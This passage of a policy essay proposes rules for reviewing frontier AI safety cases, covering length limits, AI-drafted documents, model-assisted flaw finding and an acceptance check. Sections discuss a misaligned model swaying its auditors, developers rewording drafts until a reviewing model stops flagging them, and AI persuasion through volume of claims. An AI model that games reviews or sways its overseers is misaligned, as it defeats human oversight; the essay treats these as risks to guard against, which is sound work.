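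| Fee by length | The developer pays for the reading | Publish less | Charge for argument and not for evidence |

A word limit is harder to get around than a page limit, because changing the type size or margins doesn't affect it. It should count the words in tables and captions, which the 2020 and 2024 US rules left out.

A limit on the number of claims most directly addresses the dilution problem, in which hundreds of harmless assumptions hide a false one. But the number of claims is a poor guide to how much work it takes to test them. A claim that the whole company is well run could take longer to test than ten claims about individual safeguards.

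A fee would have to be very large to make submissions shorter. Suppose four reviewers each read the whole submission at 15 pages an hour, and each costs $150 an hour. Reading then costs $40 a page, or $36,000 for a 900-page submission. A frontier AI company would barely notice a fee of that size, though the money could still pay for more reviewers.

Delay may discourage long safety cases more than a fee would. WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026) explains that a US project's sponsor can pay a fee to have an impact statement finished within one year instead of two. A safety regulator could instead lengthen the review in proportion to the length of the argument. At 15 pages an hour and six hours a day, a reviewer reads 90 pages a day, so every 90 pages of argument would add a working day before the decision. A developer racing a competitor to release a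 model would care more about a lost day than about $3,600.

The limit on the main argument is the easiest to try on a real document, such as Anthropic's 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under a flat limit of 150 pages, the company would have to remove or relocate 169 pages, more than half the card. Under a limit on the main argument, it could keep all 319 pages but would have to put its whole argument for release into 15,000 words, or about 30 pages. Six pages could cover the scope and the assumptions the argument depends on. The other 24 would hold 12 claims at two pages each, each with its threshold, reasoning, worst result and links to the evidence.

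The lone reviewer in the earlier example could not finish a single test in her 30 hours. With the limit, she would read the argument in two hours and test one claim in another 16 hours. In the remaining 12 hours, she could read another 180 pages that the argument had made her suspicious of. The four-person team could run 24 tests instead of 19, enough to test all 12 claims twice.

Twelve claims may be too few, because Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes eight numbered claims about misalignment alone. Those would take up 16 of the 24 pages and leave little room for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A separate limit for each kind of risk would work better, and a developer could test this by rewriting one existing card before anyone made it a rule. The limits would also have to cover the card and the risk report together. Otherwise the company could move its argument from the card into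 the risk report, as a US agency can move its analysis into an appendix.

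## Using AI to write and to read safety cases

Limits on length matter more now that language models let people produce text with almost no effort. The US Department of Energy (2026) reported in March that an AI tool had generated a 208-page nuclear licensing document in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. At 15 pages an hour and six useful hours a day, one person needs more than two days to read that document, which is longer than the tool took to generate it.

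Models can also read quickly, but a reviewer saves time only if the model raises few false alarms. Suppose a case has 500 assumptions, ten of them false, and a reviewer could screen them all by hand in about 83 hours. Instead, she uses a model that flags eight of the ten false assumptions along with some sound ones, and she needs an hour to check each flag. If the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 490 sound assumptions, she has about 33 flags to check and saves 50 hours. If it wrongly flags 20 per cent, she has 106 flags to check, which takes longer than screening by hand. She breaks even at about 15 per cent. At all of these rates, she misses the two false assumptions that the model didn't flag.

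### Drafting nuclear and environmental documents

Idaho National Laboratory tested using AI to draft one chapter of a safety document for a facility that will host experimental reactors (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*). A Microsoft tool retrieved passages from the laboratory's engineering records and passed them to GPT-4o, which wrote the chapter. Specialists judged it "an acceptable technical first draft" and expected the method to cut the effort of writing by about half, though they did not base that figure on a timed comparison.

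The trial was also easy in some respects. The reactor was hypothetical, and the chapter describes the plant and gives an overview of the safety case, so the trial does not show whether a model could write the hazard analysis. However, the government's secure cloud offered only older models, and newer ones may do better. Sinha Roy and colleagues say that technical precision, traceability and consistent formatting should be improved. Poor traceability would trouble a reviewer most, because a well-written chapter with weak links to its sources takes longer to check than a clumsy one with good links.

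A different tool, made by the company Everstar, produced the 208-page document by converting an existing safety analysis into the format for a commercial licence. An expert checked the result for accuracy, consistency and missing information. The Department of Energy, which is promoting the technology, praises the document's quality but gives no count of errors. It also reports that the tool identified information the application still lacked, which could help a reviewer more than the tool's speed does. According to ANS's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the team's next priority is a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, which suggests that the team expects to find some.

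Other agencies are also interested in using AI to write safety documents. *Draft Feasibility Assessment for Use of AI in Preparing Transportation Safety Analysis* (Carpenter-Graffy and Maheras, 2026) considers using it for reports on moving small reactors, which need many cross-references to regulations and earlier approvals. The US aviation regulator expects that AI can generate certification documents automatically, according to its AI roadmap, quoted in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025).

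A government laboratory's PermitAI project has collected more than 120,000 documents from US environmental reviews in a form that software can read. Zapatka and Landau used the collection to study page counts and review times, so they did not estimate how much AI drafting saves or how many errors it makes.

Faster drafting may also remove useful effort. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people write good cases because they struggle or in spite of it. If engineers come to understand their system through that struggle, a model that spares them the effort leaves them with a document they could not defend. The August 2026 proposal that decision-makers write a case about their own understanding responds to the same worry. It would be sensible to have the model convert formats and fill in cross-references, while engineers write the claims, reasoning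 and assumptions themselves.

### What ONR expects companies to disclose

In its June 2026 guidance, ONR tells inspectors to expect a safety case to be "transparent as to where and how it has made use of artificial intelligence". ONR's examples of such use are drafting text, compiling arguments and carrying out safety analysis. The company also has to oversee the work well enough to be sure that AI-generated material suits its purpose. ONR describes the guidance as initial and high-level, pending a revision of its broader principles.

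The guidance does not prescribe a format. A reviewer could do little with "we used AI to help draft this report", though a company might think that sentence was enough to comply. A more useful entry would identify the section, the model version, the model's source documents, who checked the text and against what. For the monitoring test in the earlier example, the entry might include: "A model drafted section 6 from the test report. The head of testing compared every figure with the log on 4 March."

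Naming a checker is not enough if she only signs, as QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod work shows. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that agency staff must rigorously review what models write, and that agencies must design their processes to ensure this review happens. A signature would mean more if the checker also listed the errors she corrected. If she lists none in 200 pages of AI-drafted text, a reviewer has reason to ask how closely she read it.

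### Experiments on finding flaws

Researchers have tested whether models can find flaws in safety cases, but mostly without knowing beforehand what the flaws were. *LLMs as Judges* used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four small published cases, including one for an infusion pump. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of three kinds of prompt and four review criteria, producing 960 reviews in total.

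Some of the reviews were good. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the infusion pump case claimed to have dealt with overdoses without offering any argument or evidence. However, every model sometimes made things up, for instance by referring to parts of the argument that did not exist. Models also failed to list all the duplicate labels in a case even when the prompt asked for them. A few lines of ordinary code would find every one, so reviewers should use a model only for checks that simpler software cannot do.

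The researchers had no agreed list of faults, so they could not calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Instead, one of them graded the reviews. Prompts that spelled out the steps helped a good deal. GPT-4.1's average grade for how informatively it criticised arguments improved from 2.95 to 1.2, on a scale where 1 is best. When the four models rated the quality of the cases, they agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict, so a reviewer who relied on one of them would have received a partly arbitrary verdict.

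Experts also disagree about what counts as a good objection. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 AI-generated challenges to two large safety cases, for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's particle collider. Two experts had graded whether each challenge clearly stated what was wrong, where and why. Judging by the published totals, both experts gave the "why" top marks in about half the challenges to each case. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

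These grades do not show whether the cases had the alleged flaws, because a case may already have answered a clear and reasonable challenge. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the experts' grades, and it scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. They trained it on challenges the experts agreed about, which were probably the easier ones, and it learned to imitate the experts rather than to find faults. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes using models for this purpose as promising but limited in coverage and reliant on human judgement.

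A reviewer can test how well a model finds faults by planting known ones in a copy of the case. If the model finds 12 of 20, its hit rate is about 60 per cent, although with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The reviewer can also check a sample of the model's other flags for false alarms. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test probably overstates the hit rate. But the result would apply to the model the reviewer is using, whereas the models in *LLMs as Judges* date from 2024 and early 2025.

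### A review procedure that uses a model

The procedure below uses the invented case about the language model and the simulated company networks.

1. **Extract the claims.** The model lists every claim with its page number. It can overlook claims in diagrams and tables, or merge two claims into one. The reviewer should list the claims on ten random pages herself and compare.

2. **Build the dependency map.** The model records which claims rest on which others. It cannot be relied on to find assumptions that nobody wrote down. It may also do the opposite and supply a missing link, because "the simulated networks resemble real ones" is such a natural thing to assume. The map would then look sounder than the case. Requiring a quotation from the case for every link makes this easier to catch.

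3. **Check each citation.** The model opens the cited document and looks for the passage that supports the claim. It may accept a passage that is merely on the same subject, and it cannot check a document that the developer withheld. This step also misses results that nobody cited, such as the 50 monitoring sessions that the testers left out. The reviewer therefore has to give the model the raw logs as well, and have it trace unfavourable results upwards.

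4. **List contradictions.** A model is well suited to noticing that page 12 reports no entries and page 240 reports three. But 500 claims make 124,750 pairs, and if the model wrongly reports one consistent pair in every 1,000, the reviewer gets about 125 false contradictions. Many will be results from different conditions. The model can also miss a real contradiction if the two passages use different terms for the same test.

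5. **Test the few claims that matter.** A person picks the claims that would overturn the conclusion if they were false, then obtains the evidence and tests it. Her choice depends on the earlier steps, so an assumption missing from the map will probably never reach her. She should write down her own list of the weakest points before she sees the model's.

The first four steps mostly save reading time. Reviewers still need hours to rerun an evaluation or improve its prompts, and this work accounted for most of their time in the earlier calculation for a 300-page submission.

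### Whether AI could talk a reviewer round

AI might affect a review by being persuasive as well as by being wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four pre-registered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did.

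AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims also predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

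None of this research tested how engineers judge a safety case. The participants were paid survey-takers discussing policy, where there is often no correct answer, and they had no evidence to inspect. AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), and a safety reviewer knows far more than either group. AI's persuasive effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though a review usually ends long before then.

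The results are more relevant to a reviewer who questions a chatbot about the case than to one who reads the case without a chatbot. Sinha Roy and colleagues describe plans for an AI interface through which government reviewers could query a reactor project's engineering data. Such an interface could save reviewers days of searching, but it could also answer each doubt with 300 words of confident-sounding text. A reviewer could ask for answers of no more than 50 words, with a reference for every claim, which would remove most of the chatbot's advantage in volume. Labelling the answers as AI-generated may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

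### When the reviewing model comes from the developer

A frontier AI developer's own model may be the most capable one available to review its safety case, but using it creates a conflict of interest. The developer could train the model to review its documents leniently. This could also happen by accident, since a model trained on the company's reasoning may be less likely to question it. If the same model drafted the case, it may well make the same errors when reviewing it. And if the case is about whether the model is misaligned, the review would rely on analysis by the model whose alignment is in question. Hackenburg and colleagues note the concern that misaligned systems might try to influence the people who audit them.

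Using a different company's model avoids some of these problems, although that company may have reasons to be harsh on a competitor, or lenient about practices they share. Using several models would show where they disagree. Because *LLMs as Judges* found poor agreement, a reviewer should check the passages on which models disagree rather than side with the majority.

The developer can also exploit a reviewing model that it did not build. If it knows which model and prompts the reviewer will use, it can run its draft through them and revise each flagged passage until the flags disappear. This helps if the developer fixes the faults, but rewording alone only hides them from the model. The reviewer should therefore keep the prompts private and change them between reviews.

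For a check to be independent, the reviewer would need to choose the model, fix its version and keep a full record of its prompts and answers. The reviewer would also need the raw evidence in a form the model can read. Some of that evidence is too sensitive to send to another company, so the model may have to run on computers the reviewer controls, which could mean using a weaker model.

Before relying on any model, the reviewer should test it on planted faults and then have it review the same case twice, once under the developer's name and once under a rival's. If the model raises 40 objections to the rival's version and 25 to the developer's, and repeated runs show a similar gap, the reviewer should not use it. Equal numbers would be weaker evidence of impartiality than a gap is of bias, because the model might identify the developer from the details of the case.

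## Writing these requirements into rules for frontier AI

A reviewer needs the raw logs, numbered claims and a list of every test run, whether she reads the safety case herself or gives it to a model. A frontier AI developer has little reason to supply these unless a law or its own policy requires it. Current rules specify in some detail which risks a safety document must address, but they include much less about its form.

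### What current rules require

The most detailed rules on form are European. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the model report that a developer sends to the EU's AI Office when it puts a powerful new model on the market. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the Act against these developers from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

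In the model report, the developer justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This list resembles the sign-of-failure field in an assumption register. The developer also explains its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products, but doesn't have to name an owner for each assumption. It updates the report if one of the listed conditions occurs, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

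The developer also supplies all test results relevant to the risks, explains how it prompted and scored the model, and includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss a problem, though the AI Office can ask for more. In the earlier monitoring test, the monitor could not read 50 of the 250 sessions, and five random sessions would include at least one of those about 68 per cent of the time. If a model had entered three of 149 networks, five random networks would include at least one of them only about 10 per cent of the time.

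The Code comes close to pre-registration by requiring the developer to define measurable risk tiers in a separate framework and approve that framework at least two weeks before release. This fixes the danger threshold before release, though not necessarily before the tests, and it does not fix the number of attempts or the scoring rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian approach. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement is hard to prove false.

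A format that one regulator required would probably spread, because companies can write one document for several regulators, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Company policies go further than the laws in some ways. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. OpenAI's September guidelines for training include a formal internal challenge. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, another team member looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report. The training team must respond before senior managers review the case. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected training runs if a new problem could invalidate the case.

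| Instrument | Length limit | Summary | Assumptions | Structure | Tests registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | None | Public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk | Those about use, plus conditions that would defeat the justification | Required contents, no notation | No, but risk tiers fixed two weeks before release |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None | Summaries of risk assessments | No list | Required topics | No |
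| Anthropic's policy | None | No separate format | No list | Required topics | No |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Alignment training, containment and monitoring, plus a dissent report | Not specified |

OpenAI's entries may change, because OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices when it published the guidelines.

### The power to send a submission back

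None of these instruments explicitly allows a regulator to return a submission for being too unclear to review. Two American regulators in other fields have that power.

When a nuclear operator asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change its licence, staff first carry out an acceptance review, normally within 25 working days. They check whether the application has enough technical information, in scope and depth, for them to complete a detailed review. They can accept it, give the operator a short time to supply what is missing, or decline to review it. They do not decide at this stage whether the change is safe.

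A regulator that accepts an application with too little information only postpones the problem. In 2020 the NRC accepted an application from the company Oklo to build and operate a small reactor in Idaho. In January 2022 it denied the application because Oklo had not supplied enough information on several topics, including the worst accident the reactor could credibly suffer. Oklo could apply again, but the review had lasted more than a year and a half.

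The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to file an application for a new drug. It has 60 days to decide, and can refuse if, for example, information is missing, the company did not use the required form, or the application is too poorly organised for staff to review it meaningfully. Between 2008 and 2017 it refused about 4 per cent of new drug applications and requests to approve new uses. A refused company loses a quarter of its application fee (the full fee now exceeds $4 million) and often several months. The company can also insist that the FDA file the application over the agency's objection, which offers some protection against an unreasonable refusal.

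Companies may prepare their applications carefully because they know the FDA can refuse them, so the low refusal rate does not show that the power to refuse is unimportant.

### Who pays for an unclear claim

At present the burden falls on reviewers, who each have to work out what a word like "robust" means, ask the company, or let the claim pass. The public may also bear a burden later. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that a lack of transparency makes it hard to verify safety claims and to establish liability when harm occurs.

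Liability could shift some of the cost to the developer, but only after harm has occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's policy proposals, treats liability for severe harms as what would attach consequences to the other obligations. It also notes that the proposals state liability as a single principle and leave others to turn it into a workable standard.

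A rule that unclear claims count as unproven would shift the burden of clarifying them to the developer before release. Courts do something similar with insurance policies when they read ambiguous wording against the insurer that drafted it.

Suppose a developer has weak evidence for a claim. In this invented example, reviewers accept a vague version 60 per cent of the time, because they lack the hours to establish exactly what it means, and a precise version 20 per cent of the time. The developer does better by being vague. If reviewers never accepted vague claims, it would do better by being precise, even with the same evidence. A developer with strong evidence would gain more, because its precise claim would earn credit that a competitor could not get with vague wording.

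A decision-maker who finds a claim unproven sets it aside, without assuming it is false, and asks whether the case for release still holds. If it does, the developer didn't need the claim and should cut it, so the rule also discourages padding. If it doesn't, the developer has to define its terms or find better evidence.

The rule needs a test of clarity that does not depend on one reviewer's patience. Two reviewers could separately write down a result that would disprove a claim in the safety case. If their answers conflict, the claim is unclear.

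### A one-page rule

The draft below combines the remedies from the earlier sections with an acceptance check modelled on the NRC's.

1. The developer sets out its whole argument in a summary report of at most 15,000 words, including tables and captions. Reasoning that appears only elsewhere carries no weight. Evidence has no length limit.
2. Each main claim has a number, makes one proposition, and states its threshold, conditions and duration. The result that counts most against it follows on the same page.
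3. Each claim refers to specific evidence. The developer supplies complete, numbered logs. Every unfavourable result appears in the summary report, counts towards a figure there, or falls under an exclusion fixed before the test.
4. A register lists the assumptions whose failure would overturn a main claim, each with its basis, owner, sign of failure and planned response.
5. A test counts as evidence of safety only if the developer deposited its design, scoring rule and pass threshold with the regulator before running it, and lists every run. Any test can count as evidence of danger.
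6. The developer states where it used AI to prepare the case and who checked the output. It may withhold material from the public but not from the regulator, and it lists each withheld item with a reason.
7. Within five working days, two reviewers check items 1 to 6. They pick ten claims and ten unfavourable results and try to trace each one. They return the submission if three or more trails in either set fail, or if any other defect would take more than two days to repair. They ask for smaller repairs as a supplement.
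8. The reviewers put every defect they find in one letter. If they miss the deadline, the submission goes to full review.
9. If the two reviewers separately name conflicting results that would disprove a claim, it counts as unproven until the developer rewrites it.
10. The developer does not release the model until the full review, which lasts at most 20 working days, has ended and the decision-maker has seen its findings.

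The limit of three failed trails is a compromise. A sample of ten claims has a 7 per cent chance of triggering a return if one claim in ten is untraceable, and a 95 per cent chance if half are. A limit of two would catch more poor submissions, but it would also return a submission with one untraceable claim in ten about 26 per cent of the time.

### The rule applied to a submission

Suppose the developer in the earlier examples submits 900 pages on its language model. The two reviewers find the following.

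| Finding | Item | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The argument has 14,200 words, but an appendix adds 30 pages of reasoning about monitoring | 1 | Reviewers ignore the extra reasoning |
| Claim 1, that the model can enter at most 2 per cent of well-defended networks, states its conditions and duration and reports no entries in a registered test of 149 | 2, 5 | Goes forward |
| Claim 2, that the developer will notice at least 90 of every 100 attacks, reports 190 of 200, but the log has 250 entries | 2, 3 | Returned |
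| Claim 3 is that safeguards are "robust against skilled misuse", and the reviewers name conflicting results that would disprove it | 9 | Unproven |
| Four of the 18 assumptions have no owner | 4 | Supplement |
| The developer never registered a later test on 40 networks, which the model also failed to enter | 5 | Does not count as evidence of safety |
| Three of ten claims do not lead to specific evidence | 3, 7 | Returned |

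The reviewers found the problem with Claim 2 by tracing log entries that showed no alert, most of which were missing from the summary report. The registered plan did not allow the testers to leave out the 50 unreadable sessions. The reviewers returned the submission without deciding how good a monitor ought to be.

The developer then reports 190 of 250 attacks, which supports a claim of at least 70 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence. It adds the missing page numbers and owners, and supports its response times with records of actual alerts instead of the policy it had cited. It drops Claim 3 because the argument for release didn't depend on it.

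The corrected submission passes the check, and the full review begins. The decision-maker might still refuse the release if catching 70 attacks in 100 is not enough. A developer could also pass the check with a clear, traceable claim that is false, and only the full review could reveal that.

### Objections to the rule

A company of 30 people would spend a larger share of its staff time on registering tests and keeping complete logs than a company of 3,000. Under the EU Code, small and medium-sized companies may include less detail in their model reports. This saves them work, but how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on the size of the company that built it. Free templates and an informal check before submission would reduce the work while preserving the evidence, and a regulator could exempt models that are clearly far less capable than frontier models.

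**Ritual compliance.** A developer could fill in every field without thinking about the risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could likewise become a "checkbox exercise". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, worries about the habit of listing risks in OpenAI's guidelines. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, but thinks it would be far better than current practice.

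The model rule is vulnerable because AI can fill in a register convincingly. Random traces make faking harder, since the developer does not know which log entries the reviewers will pick. The reviewers could also ask the owner of an assumption to explain, without notes, what would happen if it failed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes similar tests for decision-makers. A dissent report like OpenAI's would also help, particularly if the regulator compared it with the findings of its own reviewers. If the dissenter repeatedly missed problems that those reviewers found, the internal challenge would be a formality.

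**Confidentiality.** Under the EU Code, the AI Office sees the model report without redactions unless national security law requires them, so there is a precedent for giving a regulator access to secret material. It is harder to settle what outsiders may publish. One possible answer is in the terms that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

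The terms are weaker on what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. Under the model rule, the regulator could similarly publish the number of withheld items and state whether any would change the conclusion.

A regulator with few staff could still run the acceptance check, which needs far fewer people than the full review. Suppose five developers each make eight submissions a year. If two reviewers each spend two days on a check, at six useful hours a day, each check takes 24 hours and all 40 take 960, less than one person's working year. Full reviews of 480 hours each would take 19,200 hours, or about 15 people working for a year. If a poor submission would otherwise waste 240 hours of reading, the check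 saves time overall as long as it stops more than one submission in ten.

A regulator with only enough staff for the check could demand tidy documents that nobody then tested. It might also return submissions to keep its queue short, so the rule requires it to list every defect in one letter. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five frontier companies, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors, with an official body to accredit them and check their work. The model rule could work with either approach, but both would need the 15 people.

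The companies might adopt parts of the rule before any government does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. That body could standardise the format and the register fairly easily, but it is less clear that it would send back submissions from the companies that founded it.

The rule's biggest drawback is that it slows release. A submission that passes the first time waits five working days for the acceptance check and up to 20 for the review. That is up to five weeks in total, while the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks. If the submission is returned, repairs and another check add to the delay. The acceptance check accounts for one of the five weeks, and the rest comes from having a review at all.

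The EU Code avoids this delay by letting developers submit the report on the day of release. The AI Office can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the developer sends an interim report with its justification. By the time a regulator could send the full report back, people would already be using the model.

Some developers have begun to accept delay. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged in November that its new safety requirements slow its releases. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's frontier launches, had resigned by October. According to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he wrote that the company was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

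Developers could shorten the wait by submitting test plans and the assumption register while the model is still in training. Reviewers could then check those early and spend the five days on the results. For a minor update, the developer could submit only what had changed, if reviewers had fully tested an earlier version. An urgent security fix should not have to wait five weeks, so the regulator would need the power to allow its release first and review it afterwards.
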